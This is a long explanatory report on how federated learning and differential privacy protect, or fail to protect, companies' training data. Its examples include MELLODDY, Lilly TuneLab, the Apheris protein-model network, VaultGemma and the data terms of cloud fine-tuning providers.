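MELLODDY's private heads protect a company only while they stay private. Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy*, studied what happens when a company publishes a complete model or sells its predictions online. Two of the researchers had also worked on MELLODDY. The study gave the attacker only the model's outputs and used stronger general-purpose attacks than the Budapest team had.

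In one example, the model was trained on 859 molecules to predict whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. The attack identified 23 of the 859 with no false alarms, where guessing would have found 2. Combining two attacks identified 53. The researchers had used standard techniques to discourage memorisation.

The attacks worked best on the molecules a company would most want to hide. Of the 23 molecules, 21 belonged to the rarer class, here the ones that cannot enter the brain. In many drug-discovery data sets, the rarer class is the few compounds that work. The journal version (2025) adds that the exposed molecules tended to be unlike the others in the training data.

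Larger data sets leaked less, which is encouraging for a pool of 20 million. Models that treat a molecule as a network of linked atoms leaked least, and attacks on them did no better than guessing on the two largest data sets. MELLODDY used fingerprints, which leaked more. A similar project today could start with network models, which were also among the most accurate.

The attacker needs data similar to the training data, which a rival drug company usually has. The attack can confirm that a suspected molecule was in the training data, but it can't reveal molecules the attacker doesn't already suspect. In MELLODDY, P could not run it against Q because P had no access to Q's head, but it could if Q later put its finished model on a public website.

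Researchers are still working on the trade-off that MELLODDY faced. *FLiPD* (Chandran, Önen and Schneider, 2026) combines differential privacy with multi-party computation, the family of cryptographic methods that includes secure aggregation. In principle, the cryptography would hide which company had a compound, and the noise added for differential privacy would hide whether any of them had it. *FPLIER* (2026), which presents a federated model of gene activity, leaves differential privacy for later work but substantially reduces membership inference by adding public data and using fewer dimensions. MELLODDY's companies could have tried adding public data by mixing public compounds into their batches.

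### What could still reach a rival

The project's public claims went beyond what its tests showed. Owkin's Mathieu Galtier, who coordinated the project, told Tech.eu it had shown that federated learning protects commercially sensitive data, so that "no one loses out when collaborating". This claim is fair for some kinds of information but doubtful for others.

The risk of copied records is low because assay results stayed with their owners and the trunk produces lists of numbers that mean little to a chemist. But Pejo and colleagues did not try to rebuild an unknown compound from an update. They concentrated on membership inference because, if it failed, more ambitious attacks would probably fail too. It succeeded, so their work does not rule out those attacks.

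P could learn that some other company had a molecule, though not which company. That alone can be valuable, because if P is about to patent a compound and finds that a rival has been testing it too, P can file sooner. The protection also depends on there being several plausible owners. If only one of the ten companies is known to work on a disease, the masks hide very little about who has a compound for it.

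Leaks of **general facts about a company** are the least tested risk. The companies' updates might reveal, for example, that others had begun testing a new family of molecules in large numbers. *Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2020) cites research that used updates to infer properties of a group of training records as well as the presence of single ones. An attacker can learn what a group of records has in common without recognising any one of them, so the Budapest team's reasoning about membership inference does not settle whether such leaks are possible. Summing the updates of nine rivals blurs these facts, but one company's departure would expose them in the same way as a compound.

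All ten companies agreed to the purpose, which was to build a better model. The benefits were not necessarily fair. A company with a huge archive helped its rivals more than they helped it, and secure aggregation prevented anyone from measuring by how much. Oldenhof and colleagues note that this would be a problem if the members ever sold the model and had to divide the money.

Companies outside the group got nothing from the pooled data. The project's slides, *Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery*, mention a plan to offer the platform as a paid service, so that other companies could run their own federated training. Selling those companies the trained trunk would have helped them more, but Pejo and colleagues warned that a buyer could then attack it too.

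## Lilly TuneLab and the AI Structural Biology network: federated learning as a service

Drug companies outside MELLODDY's ten members can now join a federated network run by another company. Eli Lilly, a large drug maker, launched TuneLab in September 2025, mainly for small biotech firms. Apheris, a Berlin software company, runs the AI Structural Biology (AISB) network for nine large drug companies. In both, participants train a shared model on their own data and send back only model updates. But Lilly competes with some of its contributors, while Apheris presents itself as a neutral coordinator.

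### What a biotech gives and gets in TuneLab

Lilly launched TuneLab with 18 models, according to Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's new AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch*. Some assess antibodies, and others predict properties of small molecules, such as how well they dissolve. TuneLab covers many of the safety and absorption questions on which MELLODDY's members gained most.

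DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Lilly Launches AI Drug-Discovery Platform for Biotech Partners* reports that Lilly trained the models on results for hundreds of thousands of molecules, which it estimates cost more than $1 billion to obtain. Selected biotechs pay nothing for access and contribute training data in return. In the launch statement quoted in Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly invites biotechs to use its new AI platform*, Lilly said this would improve the models "for the benefit of others in the ecosystem". Participants therefore know from the start that their data will help other firms, whereas many of Slack's clients learned this only from a web page.

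Biotechs can also join through Revvity Signals, which sells software for managing laboratory data. Its *TuneLab-at-Revvity Federated Learning Program* (2026) sets a minimum of 1,000 experimental results a year, such as five tests on each of 200 molecules. An antibody firm can qualify with a single test on 125 antibodies. Firms can also count old results.

One cycle works like this:

1. The biotech's chemists use the models to decide which molecules to make.
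2. They make the molecules and test them.
3. The biotech retrains the matching models on the results, inside its own account in Revvity's cloud.
4. It sends the retrained models, encrypted, to a "federation partner", an outside AI company that Lilly has chosen.
5. The partner combines the models from all participants, checks the result and sends it back to them.

At launch, TuneLab ran on a platform from Rhino Federated Computing, according to *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs* (Buntz, 2025).

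### A sponsor that competes with its contributors

Lilly's position resembles Amazon's on its marketplace. Lilly leads the programme, approves every applicant and signs a model-sharing agreement with each one, and it also develops drugs that may compete with theirs.

Having an outside company combine the models is a sensible precaution, because Lilly does not have to handle any single firm's update. But that company works for Lilly, and Revvity Signals does not mention secure aggregation. Encryption protects a model only on its way to the outside company, which normally has to decrypt it to combine it with the others.

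The attacks on MELLODDY's combined updates showed that sharing only model updates can still reveal information about the training data. Revvity Signals nevertheless says that other organisations, including Lilly, cannot know about a TuneLab partner's training data, because the partner sends back only updated models. TuneLab's models may be harder to attack, but only a similar test could establish that.

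A model update can also expose a firm's contribution if few firms supplied data for it. Suppose thirty firms have joined TuneLab, but only one has new results on the viscosity of antibodies. The whole change in the viscosity model then comes from that firm, and anyone who can inspect the old and new versions can study its contribution separately. Lilly may be able to tell which firm it was, because participants have to share their experimental protocols with Lilly, and a viscosity protocol shows that the firm runs the test. Requiring at least five firms to contribute before a model is updated would reduce this risk, but the programme's published minimum applies only to the number of results.

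Revvity Signals also doesn't state who owns the improved models, whether Lilly may use them for its own drugs, or what a firm keeps when it leaves. Participants have to look for those terms in their agreement with Lilly. Goodwin's *Proprietary Data and Specialist AI* (2026), a law firm's guide that uses TuneLab as an example, lists ownership of improvements among the questions with "no established answers". It also warns that a company can't easily withdraw data once a model has been trained on it. In TuneLab, Lilly never receives the files, so a standard clause requiring it to delete them wouldn't help a firm that leaves.

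### Five drug companies fine-tune a protein model

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein. Co-folding models predict the shape that the drug and protein form together, which helps chemists design a better fit. One of these models is OpenFold3, whose developers tried to replicate Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3 (Science News, *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*).

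These models learn mainly from a public archive of more than 240,000 protein structures. Only about 10,600 of those contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Drug companies have thousands more such structures in their own files, and each may reveal both a secret compound and the protein the company hopes to target with it.

AbbVie, Boehringer Ingelheim, Johnson & Johnson and Sanofi were early members of the network (Apheris, *Powering the AI Structural Biology Consortium to Help Accelerate Drug Discovery*). AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson started the first project, and Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined them in October 2025 (Apheris, *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors*, 2025).

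Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how the five companies trained the model. They first agreed on a common data format and on a way to divide their structures into training and test sets without showing each other the structures. Each company then installed Apheris' software on its own systems and trained a copy of OpenFold3 there. In each round, every company trained its copy for ten steps and then sent out an update of about two gigabytes.

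No round could finish until all five updates had arrived. Apheris chose this method mainly so that companies with faster computers would not have more influence on the model. Each company used 16 graphics processors, and the training took almost a month.

The five companies tested the model on 1,056 private structures they had withheld from training. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports that the share of drug molecules placed correctly rose from 28.9 to 46.8 per cent, or about 190 more structures. The share of high-quality predictions of the contacts between drug and protein rose from 35.6 to 52.1 per cent. The best public model trailed the shared one by 10 or 11 percentage points on both measures.

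These gains are measured against a public model, whereas MELLODDY's much smaller gains were measured against each company's own model. A company would have achieved part of the gains here by fine-tuning the public model on its own data alone. Apheris says the shared model also beat every model fine-tuned by a single company, but its summary of the results does not give the margin.

### The network's safeguards

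Apheris promises members that:

- their data stays on their own systems, and they decide which computations may run on it;
- tests with known attacks confirm that the trained models do not leak sensitive information;
- contracts separate what each company brought from what the project created, and the companies that took part own the resulting weights.

The ownership rule settles the question that TuneLab's published terms leave open. It also keeps companies that do not join the project from getting the model, although a member could still withhold its best structures.

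The promise about attacks is harder to assess. One attack's failure doesn't show that others would fail, and Apheris's page about the network doesn't name the attacks or give their success rates. MELLODDY published both, including the attacks that worked. The most successful attack relied on how MELLODDY's model read molecules, so it may not work on OpenFold3, but a different attack might.

The leaks that MELLODDY's team found when membership changed could also occur here, because members choose which projects to join. In the first project, a company that was not ready for one training cycle could enter the next.

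AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are training a second model, AISB Bind, to predict how tightly a molecule attaches to a protein. It will learn from structures, measurements of binding strength and results of large screening tests.

Apheris does not compete with its members the way Lilly does, but it has other customers. It also sells Foundry, which it describes as bringing together capabilities already used in its networks. Members own the weights, so Apheris should need their permission to sell the trained model itself. It is less clear whether Apheris may use what it learned from running the project, such as which training settings worked, for a member's rivals.

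### What 21 practitioners said about trust

Lilly and Apheris both rely on contracts and a central organiser, which seems to be normal. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) is based on interviews with 21 people who had worked on federated learning between organisations. The Carnegie Mellon researchers sought participants from organisations that own data, companies that provide the software, and research groups that help with projects. Between May and September 2025, they interviewed each person on Zoom for 30 to 60 minutes, with open questions about the person's role, how far the project had got and what stood in its way.

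All the interviewees said their projects operated under legal contracts between organisations that already had a relationship. The contracts covered how to train, what data to contribute, who could use the model, and penalties. Every deployed network had a single trusted coordinator, usually the member leading the project, which handled tasks like admitting members and combining their models.

Kuo and colleagues point out that a contract does not defend a network against an attack, though it gives the victim legal recourse. If the contract forbids using the shared model to check for another company's molecules, a biotech could sue a rival that did so, but it could not make its molecules secret again. It would first have to discover the check, which the rival can run on its own computers. Goodwin adds that trade secret law does not prevent reverse engineering unless a contract prohibits it,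 so without such a clause the biotech might have no claim.

A coordinator is convenient for rivals who would rather not deal with each other. An interviewee in finance said outside participants wanted to talk only to the interviewee's organisation. But everyone then depends on one party, and another interviewee expected people to stop accepting this eventually. Some interviewees thought their projects did not need technical protections such as differential privacy. One, at a healthcare platform, said its current collaborations did not require them.

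Ten of the 21 interviewees worked for software platforms, seven were researchers, and only four worked for organisations that own data. Platform staff know many networks, but they have a reason to describe the usual arrangements as good enough. Ten interviewees worked on projects that had not gone beyond a proof of concept. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective is mainly American and that most applications were in healthcare and finance.

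The interviews are good evidence that contracts and coordinators are common in quite different fields, and they help explain why. They don't show that every network works this way. Even if the 21 had been a random sample of networks, finding no exceptions would be compatible with about 13 per cent of networks working differently. Interviews also can't show how often members attack a shared model, since a successful attacker would have good reason not to mention it.

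### When it pays to train with a rival

Interviewees also worried about fairness, because the companies with the least data often gain the most from a shared model. According to Kuo and colleagues, networks therefore tend to form among organisations of similar size that contribute similar amounts. The first AISB project fits this pattern, since each of its five members contributed several thousand structures. TuneLab does not, because Lilly has far more data than any small biotech.

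Nguyen, Van Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, treat the decision to contribute as a balance between the gain from a better model, the cost of training and the loss from strengthening competitors. A simplified version for wholesaler A is:

A's net gain = A's gain from the model − (share of B's extra profit taken from A × B's extra profit due to A's data) − A's cost

Suppose a shared forecasting model would earn A an extra €100,000 a year and B an extra €150,000, and that taking part costs each of them €20,000. The table shows three situations, in thousands of euros.

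| Situation | A's gain | B's extra profit due to A's data | Share taken from A | A's loss to B | A's cost | A's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B train alone and compete a little | 100 | 150 | 20% | 30 | 20 | +50 |
| A and B train alone and compete hard | 100 | 150 | 60% | 90 | 20 | −10 |
| A joins B and 48 distant wholesalers; A and B compete hard | 100 | 10 | 60% | 6 | 20 | +74 |

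If A and B are the only companies training the model, B's model improves only if A takes part. A should contribute if the two sell mostly to different customers, but not if they compete for the same ones. A breaks even when about 53 per cent of B's extra profit comes at A's expense.

In the large pool, B gets most of its improvement from the other 48 firms, whether or not A joins. If A stays out, B earns an extra €140,000 and takes 60 per cent of it from A, so A loses €84,000. If A joins, it gains €100,000, loses €90,000 to B and pays €20,000. That leaves A €10,000 worse off than if the pool did not exist, but €74,000 better off than if it stayed out. A firm's decision to contribute is therefore weak evidence that it likes the arrangement.

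Payments between members can also help. When A and B train alone and compete hard, B gains €150,000, loses €60,000 to A and pays €20,000, leaving it €70,000 ahead. If B paid A €30,000, A would be €20,000 ahead and B €40,000. But if 90 per cent of each firm's gain came at the other's expense, they would lose a combined €15,000, and no payment between them could leave both ahead.

Nguyen and colleagues propose payments of this kind, which favour firms when the model makes smaller errors on their data. In their simulations, stronger competition led firms to generate less artificial training data and reduced the total benefit, while higher payments encouraged firms to contribute. The simulations used standard image collections, and real firms might misreport their errors to get paid. Kuo and colleagues found that clients and platforms do not actively consider formal payment schemes, but instead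 negotiate specific concerns case by case.

By this calculation, a small biotech should join TuneLab. It gets models it could not build itself, and its 200 molecules hardly strengthen Lilly, which trained the models on hundreds of thousands. Lilly may benefit if its models become an industry standard, which is one of its aims, according to Drug Discovery News.

The formula leaves out the risk of a leak, however. If a rival's discovery of the biotech's main compound would cost the biotech €20 million, a 1 per cent chance of that is an expected loss of €200,000, which could be more than the models are worth to the company. Lilly, with its many molecules, could withstand the exposure of one more easily than a small biotech that may have only one that matters.

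## VaultGemma: what differential privacy protects when the client is a company

The contracts behind most federated networks let a member sue after a leak. Differential privacy limits how much can leak, no matter what the attacker already knows. MELLODDY's members rejected it because it made their model too inaccurate. But in September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy from the first step. Google also published the exact guarantee, so we can work out how well the same guarantee would protect wholesaler A.

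### The definition

Suppose a vendor trains its model twice, once with a café's order in the data and once without it. Training involves random choices, so the two models would differ a little even if the data were identical. Differential privacy requires that including the order make almost no further difference. Nobody who examines a finished model can then tell with much confidence whether the order was in the data.

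The formal version is:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure, D and D′ are two data sets that differ by one unit of data, and S is any set of possible outcomes, such as all the models that complete this order correctly. The formula must also hold with D and D′ swapped. Adding or removing one unit can therefore change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε (e is about 2.718), apart from δ, which is roughly the chance that the limit fails.

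Suppose B starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the order is in the data. If we ignore δ, B can end up at most 62 per cent sure when ε is 0.5, 88 per cent sure when ε is 2, and 99.3 per cent sure when ε is 5. The protection weakens quickly as ε grows because ε is an exponent. At ε = 10 the multiplier is about 22,000.

The formula does not define the unit. It can be an order, a person or a whole company, so a vendor's ε is uninformative until the vendor names the unit.

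### Clipping and noise

The usual training method is a modified version of the ordinary one. Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, describe its steps:

1. For each example in a batch, the computer calculates a separate update to the weights, called a gradient.
2. It clips each gradient, which means shrinking any that is longer than a set limit. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
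3. It averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the average.
4. It moves the weights by the noisy average, while a separate program keeps track of how much privacy all the steps have used up.

Clipping limits how much any one example can change the weights, and the noise hides the influence that remains. Without clipping, one very unusual order could change the weights more than any fixed amount of noise would hide.

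### What Google promised

VaultGemma has one billion weights, which is small for a language model. Google trained it on the same mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles as its Gemma 2 models, about 13 trillion tokens. Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a differential privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to sequences, which don't always match documents. Google packed several short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. A long document, or one that Google sampled repeatedly, therefore has weaker protection than the published guarantee for a single sequence.

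Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation in the usual way, by prompting it with 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of its training data and checking whether it produced the next 50. Google also counted near-copies, with up to 10 per cent of the text changed. It found no copies of either kind, while every ordinary Gemma model it tested had memorised some text. If the samples were random, the true rate for this test is very probably below about three in a million.

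Differential privacy lowered the model's quality. The table shows percentage scores for VaultGemma, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
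| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that the model performs about as well as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier. Six years would be closer, since the comparison is with GPT-2, which came out in 2019.

### Has 2026 closed the gap?

Most vendors would fine-tune a public model (train it further) on their clients' data instead of training one from scratch. Several results from 2026 concern this cheaper approach.

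Grigorenko and colleagues at JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, fine-tuned a code-completion model with four billion weights on the company's own code, using differential privacy at ε ≈ 30. On a score for how closely its suggestions matched the real code, the private model got 74.8, the ordinary fine-tuned model 75.3, and the model before fine-tuning 69.3. A membership inference attack scored 0.901 on the ordinary model and 0.606 on the private one, where 0.5 is guessing. These results are encouraging, but the ordinary model had learned from 100 times as many examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise. The low attack score is also evidence about only one attack, and the formal guarantee adds almost nothing to it because e³⁰ is about 10 trillion.

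*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports quality comparable to ordinary training on production-scale models. The method protects only people's choices about which of two answers they liked better. A vendor could use it to hide A's ratings of the assistant, but not A's orders. For fine-tuning on the text itself, *DP-SelFT* (2026) still reports losses of several points on standard language tests.

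The noise can also lead a model to invent facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a six-billion-weight model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on science and AI that had not been in its original training data. They then had it write articles on the AI topics and checked the individual claims. Without differential privacy, 37.7 per cent of the claims were correct, compared with 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8. The model before fine-tuning scored 32.9 per cent, slightly higher than at ε = 8. A private model learned a fact only if it recurred several times, and often made something up instead of leaving the fact out. An assistant that had seen A's new delivery times only once might therefore invent some.

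### One client, a thousand sequences

The general rule for groups, which Liu and Li (2026), in *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy*, restate, is that protection of ε for one record becomes protection of k × ε for k records together. With VaultGemma's ε of 2, the bound weakens like this:

| Sequences from one client | Bound on ε | How much likelier any outcome can become |
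|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 times |
| 2 | 4 | 55 times |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 times |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million times |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | a number with 869 digits |

The bound in the last row rules out nothing. The failure term δ grows even faster. VaultGemma's δ is about one in nine billion for one sequence, but under the same rule it passes 1 at thirteen sequences, and the guarantee is then empty. A calculation tailored to Google's training method would give a tighter bound for thirteen sequences, but not a useful one for a thousand.

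A would reach a thousand sequences in a little over three months if it sends 200 order lines an evening and each line takes 50 tokens. A thousand sequences hold about 20,000 lines of that length.

Even the café owners get less protection than they might expect. A café that orders every week for three years appears in 156 orders, so with ε = 2 per order, the bound for all its orders together is ε = 312. Sinha and McKenna write that protecting all of a user's data together would be better where it is clear which data belongs to whom. Google could hardly do this with text from the open web, but a vendor knows which client sent each order.

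*On Privacy and Confidentiality of Communications in Organizational Graphs* (2021) makes a similar point about email. It distinguishes a company's confidentiality from its employees' privacy, and argues that ignoring the links between messages produces a "fictional promise of privacy". A's June promotion may come up in forty order notes, so hiding any one of them does not hide the promotion.

Vendors have treated the individual person as the unit of privacy for years. *Boosting Model Performance through Differentially Private Model Aggregation* (2018) proposed pooling data from the clients of Bluecore, which sells marketing software to online shops. The aim was to prevent any company from learning precise information about an individual customer in another's data, but one shop could still learn a good deal about another's customers in general.

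### Making the company the unit

The vendor could instead protect everything A contributes as one unit. Suppose each client supplies one number between 0 and 1, such as its profit margin, and the vendor wants to publish the average. If one client's number changes from 0 to 1, an average over n clients moves by 1/n. The Gaussian mechanism, which adds noise from a bell curve, needs noise with a standard deviation of:

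σ = (1/n) × √(2 × ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the calculation is:

- 1.25/δ is 125,000, and its natural logarithm is 11.74.
- Twice that is 23.47, and the square root is 4.84.
- Dividing by 0.5 gives 9.69, so σ = 9.69/n.

With 10 clients the noise is 0.97, and with 10,000 it is 0.00097. If the true average margin is 0.22, the published figure for 10 clients would fall between −0.75 and 1.19 about two thirds of the time, a range too wide to be useful. The figure for 10,000 clients would fall between 0.219 and 0.221 equally often.

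Each round of training releases a new average, and the noise needed per round to keep the same total guarantee grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Over 100 rounds, the noise in each round must be ten times as large as for a single round.

| Clients | Noise in a single average | Noise per round, over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.0097 | 0.097 |
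| 10,000 | 0.00097 | 0.0097 |

A vendor with a few hundred clients can publish a rough average under company-level privacy, and one with a few thousand can publish an accurate one. Training a model with this protection takes many thousands of clients, or a much larger ε. Larger models are harder still, because the cap applies to a client's whole update while the noise goes into every weight. JetBrains trained only a small adapter partly for this reason.

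More data from the same clients doesn't solve the problem. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (2021) points out that with the standard methods, the error from the noise stays the same however much data each user contributes. A's ten years of orders would count for no more than B's two, because both firms face the same cap. That would settle A's complaint that it helps B more than B helps A, but only by discarding most of what A could contribute.

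### Why a guarantee for records lets averages through

Suppose 60 per cent of A's 50,000 orders come from the north, and A wants to keep this secret. The vendor protects each order with ε = 0.5. Removing one order changes the share by at most about 0.002 percentage points, so a little noise is enough to hide any single order. The same formula gives noise of 9.69/50,000, or 0.02 percentage points. The vendor could publish A's northern share almost exactly and still keep its promise to protect each order.

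Differential privacy is meant to let researchers learn that smokers get more lung cancer without learning whether a particular smoker took part in the study. Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma essentially cannot supply a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that many sequences support. A's secret is a pattern across many orders, which differential privacy is not designed to hide.

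Property inference attacks try to recover such patterns. Huang and colleagues tested them on sets of 6,500 medical conversations in which women were 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the patients, with three sets for each share. When they trained Meta's Llama 3 to reproduce whole conversations, counting the women in its output gave estimates that were off by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points on average. Asking the model directly for the share gave errors of 4 to 18 points.

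In their 2026 follow-up, Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who has similar data. This attacker trains models on data with known shares of women, records how often words such as "his" and "female" appear in their output, and uses the pattern to estimate the share in the target model's training data. The estimates were off by 3.3 points, compared with 13 for guessing. After the researchers adjusted the model to produce equal numbers of men and women, counting patients in its output worked no better than guessing, but the word attack was still off by only 7 to 8 points.

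Neither experiment used differential privacy, so both measure what an ordinary model reveals. The noise that differential privacy adds might blur such shares somewhat as a side effect, since a private model learns less of everything. But the guarantee does not require any blurring, as the example of the 50,000 orders shows, and *QuanText* (2026) cites earlier work in which differential privacy only weakly protected aggregate statistics.

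*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference is not a significant privacy risk, because a general fact about a data set can hardly reveal anything about one person in it. That is right about the café owners, but it doesn't help A, whose regional mix is such a general fact. The RealPage order reflects the same concern, since it bars the company from showing landlords even averages of their rivals' figures. The paper makes a partial exception for attacks on one participant in federated learning, if that participant's data covers only a few people.

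A different definition of privacy can protect the general fact itself. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) describes one, "attribute privacy", but notes that it does not directly limit an attacker's accuracy. Attribute privacy also requires the vendor to know in advance which facts A wants to hide. Company-level privacy does not, because it covers everything A contributes.

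### When several organisations each release something

A guarantee also weakens when the vendor uses the same data in more than one release. If the vendor retrains its model every month and protects A with ε = 0.5 each time, the ε values add up to 6 after a year, and the multiplier is about 400. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but it still rises with every new model.

Liu and Li study the same effect across organisations. If a person appears in the records of k hospitals, and each hospital publishes one protected fact about that person, the guarantees add up to k × ε. That is a worst case, so they ask when an attacker could actually work out who the person is.

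In their model, each hospital answers a yes-or-no question about one unnamed patient and randomly gives the wrong answer some of the time. At ε = 1 it answers truthfully 73 per cent of the time. The attacker knows the true answers for everyone in the population and picks the person who fits best. One answer is nearly useless, but the number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the population:

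k* ≈ 8 × ln(n) / ε²

This approximation holds for small ε. For 500 people at ε = 1, the exact version gives a threshold of about 56 hospitals. In simulations, the attacker was right half the time at roughly one and a half times the threshold, which here is about 84 hospitals. With the Gaussian noise used in model training, the threshold would be about 24 times as high.

Liu and Li also construct a case in which an attacker learns nothing from either of two releases alone but learns something by comparing them. One organisation holds a random code, and the other holds the secret scrambled with that code.

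The theory protects individual people, so it applies to a café owner who buys from several wholesalers but not to A's margin. It has been tried only on artificial data and assumes that the organisations choose their noise independently. *Adaptive Privacy of Sequential Data Releases Under Collusion* (2026) studies the alternative, in which each release takes account of earlier ones. When requests overlapped, its method leaked less without losing accuracy, because it could reuse information that had already been released. A single vendor can do this easily because it knows everything it has released, but rival wholesalers who each publish their own figures cannot do it without talking to each other.

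### What the defenders can answer

Record-level privacy still stops the most embarrassing kind of leak. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) put 800 email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. They trained four small models three times each, then gave each one the text before an address or number to see whether it would supply the rest.

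Without differential privacy, Google's Gemma 2 model with two billion weights leaked 47 per cent of the items that appeared five times in its training data and 88 per cent of those that appeared ten times. With ε = 5, the four models leaked nothing in 9,600 attempts, even for items that appeared 50 times. The group privacy rule guarantees only ε = 250 for 50 copies, so the models leaked far less than their guarantee allows. Clipping without noise was unreliable. It delayed the leaks in some models, but Llama 3.2 still leaked every item that appeared 50 times.

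The researchers caution that stronger attacks might recover more, and they tested only models of one to two billion weights. Accuracy also fell sharply. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Gemma 2 fell from 87 to 74 per cent and Llama 3.2 from 79 to 47 per cent. Guessing would score about 33 per cent.

VaultGemma, one of the four models, leaked 46 per cent of the items it had been trained on 50 times when it was fine-tuned without differential privacy. Google's guarantee covers only the text that Google used, so a vendor that builds on VaultGemma has to protect its clients' data separately. Google is trying to make this easier. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a conference talk (Sinha, 2026), presented tools for checking privately tuned models and running them in the cloud.

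Differential privacy is worth having for A because B's staff could not get a customer's phone number or a negotiated price out of the assistant word for word, and the café owners would be much safer. A vendor that offered it with ε stated per order would be making a meaningful promise, as long as it did not claim to protect A's business.

Defenders can also point out that many pools are large. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (2026) mentions that the credit bureau Experian has more than 12,000 data contributors. An average over that many needs noise of only 0.0008 to protect a whole company at ε = 0.5, and an average over Atlassian's 300,000 clients needs only 0.00003. A vendor that publishes simple averages over pools this large has little excuse for protecting only individual records.

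But the noise depends on the number of clients behind each figure. If Atlassian compared a client with 40 similar firms, the noise would rise to 0.24. The vendor with fifty wholesalers would need 0.19, nearly as much as an average margin of 0.22. A client has the most to fear from other clients in a small group of direct competitors, and company-level noise reduces accuracy most for these groups. A vendor in that position can promise less protection, or it can stop pooling data and train a separate model for each client.

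## Azure, Bedrock and OpenAI: a separate model for each client

A software vendor that wants a separate model for each of its fifty wholesalers can rent a general language model from a large provider and fine-tune a private version on each client's orders. Vendors rarely build such models from scratch. Microsoft sells this service through its Azure cloud, and AWS sells it through Bedrock, which offers models from Amazon and other companies. OpenAI sells it through its API, which lets other firms' software use its models.

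Azure, Bedrock and OpenAI don't train their general models on business clients' data unless the client agrees, and they reserve a fine-tuned model for the customer that ordered it. Slack and Atlassian train on client data unless the client objects, which not all clients can do.

### What the three providers promise

In a documentation page last updated on 3 October 2025, Microsoft promises that prompts, answers and training data "are NOT available to other customers". It also says that it does not train general models on them without the customer's "permission or instruction", and that a fine-tuned model is "available exclusively for your use". The word "instruction" calls for some caution, because Slack's clients gave one by accepting standard terms.

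AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs*, online in early December 2026, rule out training any model on customers' Bedrock inputs or outputs. AWS's *Amazon Model Training & Privacy* includes an exception for Amazon's own models, "unless a customer consents". On fine-tuning, the AWS service terms of 11 May 2026 state, "You will have exclusive use of your customized model."

OpenAI has not trained on API data since 1 March 2023 "unless you explicitly opt in", according to its developer documentation of November 2026. OpenAI promises on its business privacy page, updated on 8 January 2026, that custom models "are yours alone to use".

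| | Microsoft Azure | Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains general models on client data by default | No | No | No |
| Who may use a fine-tuned model | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| Text the provider may keep to check for abuse | Samples, after signs of abuse | Up to 30 days for some models | Up to 30 days by default |
| How a customer can allow training | Permission or instruction | Consent | Opt-in settings, some with rewards |

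### The exceptions

All three providers check for misuse, such as attempts to produce illegal material. Microsoft's software scans for suspicious patterns and may select some of a customer's prompts and answers for review, usually by another AI model and sometimes by authorised employees. Bedrock's rules vary by model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, online in November 2026, AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the software flags. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only flagged traffic. AWS does not share any of this text with the models' developers.

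OpenAI lets approved customers keep their text out of these logs, but reserves the right to withdraw that option for particular models. A few of the provider's employees might read one of A's orders during abuse checks, but the checks do not give B a way to read it.

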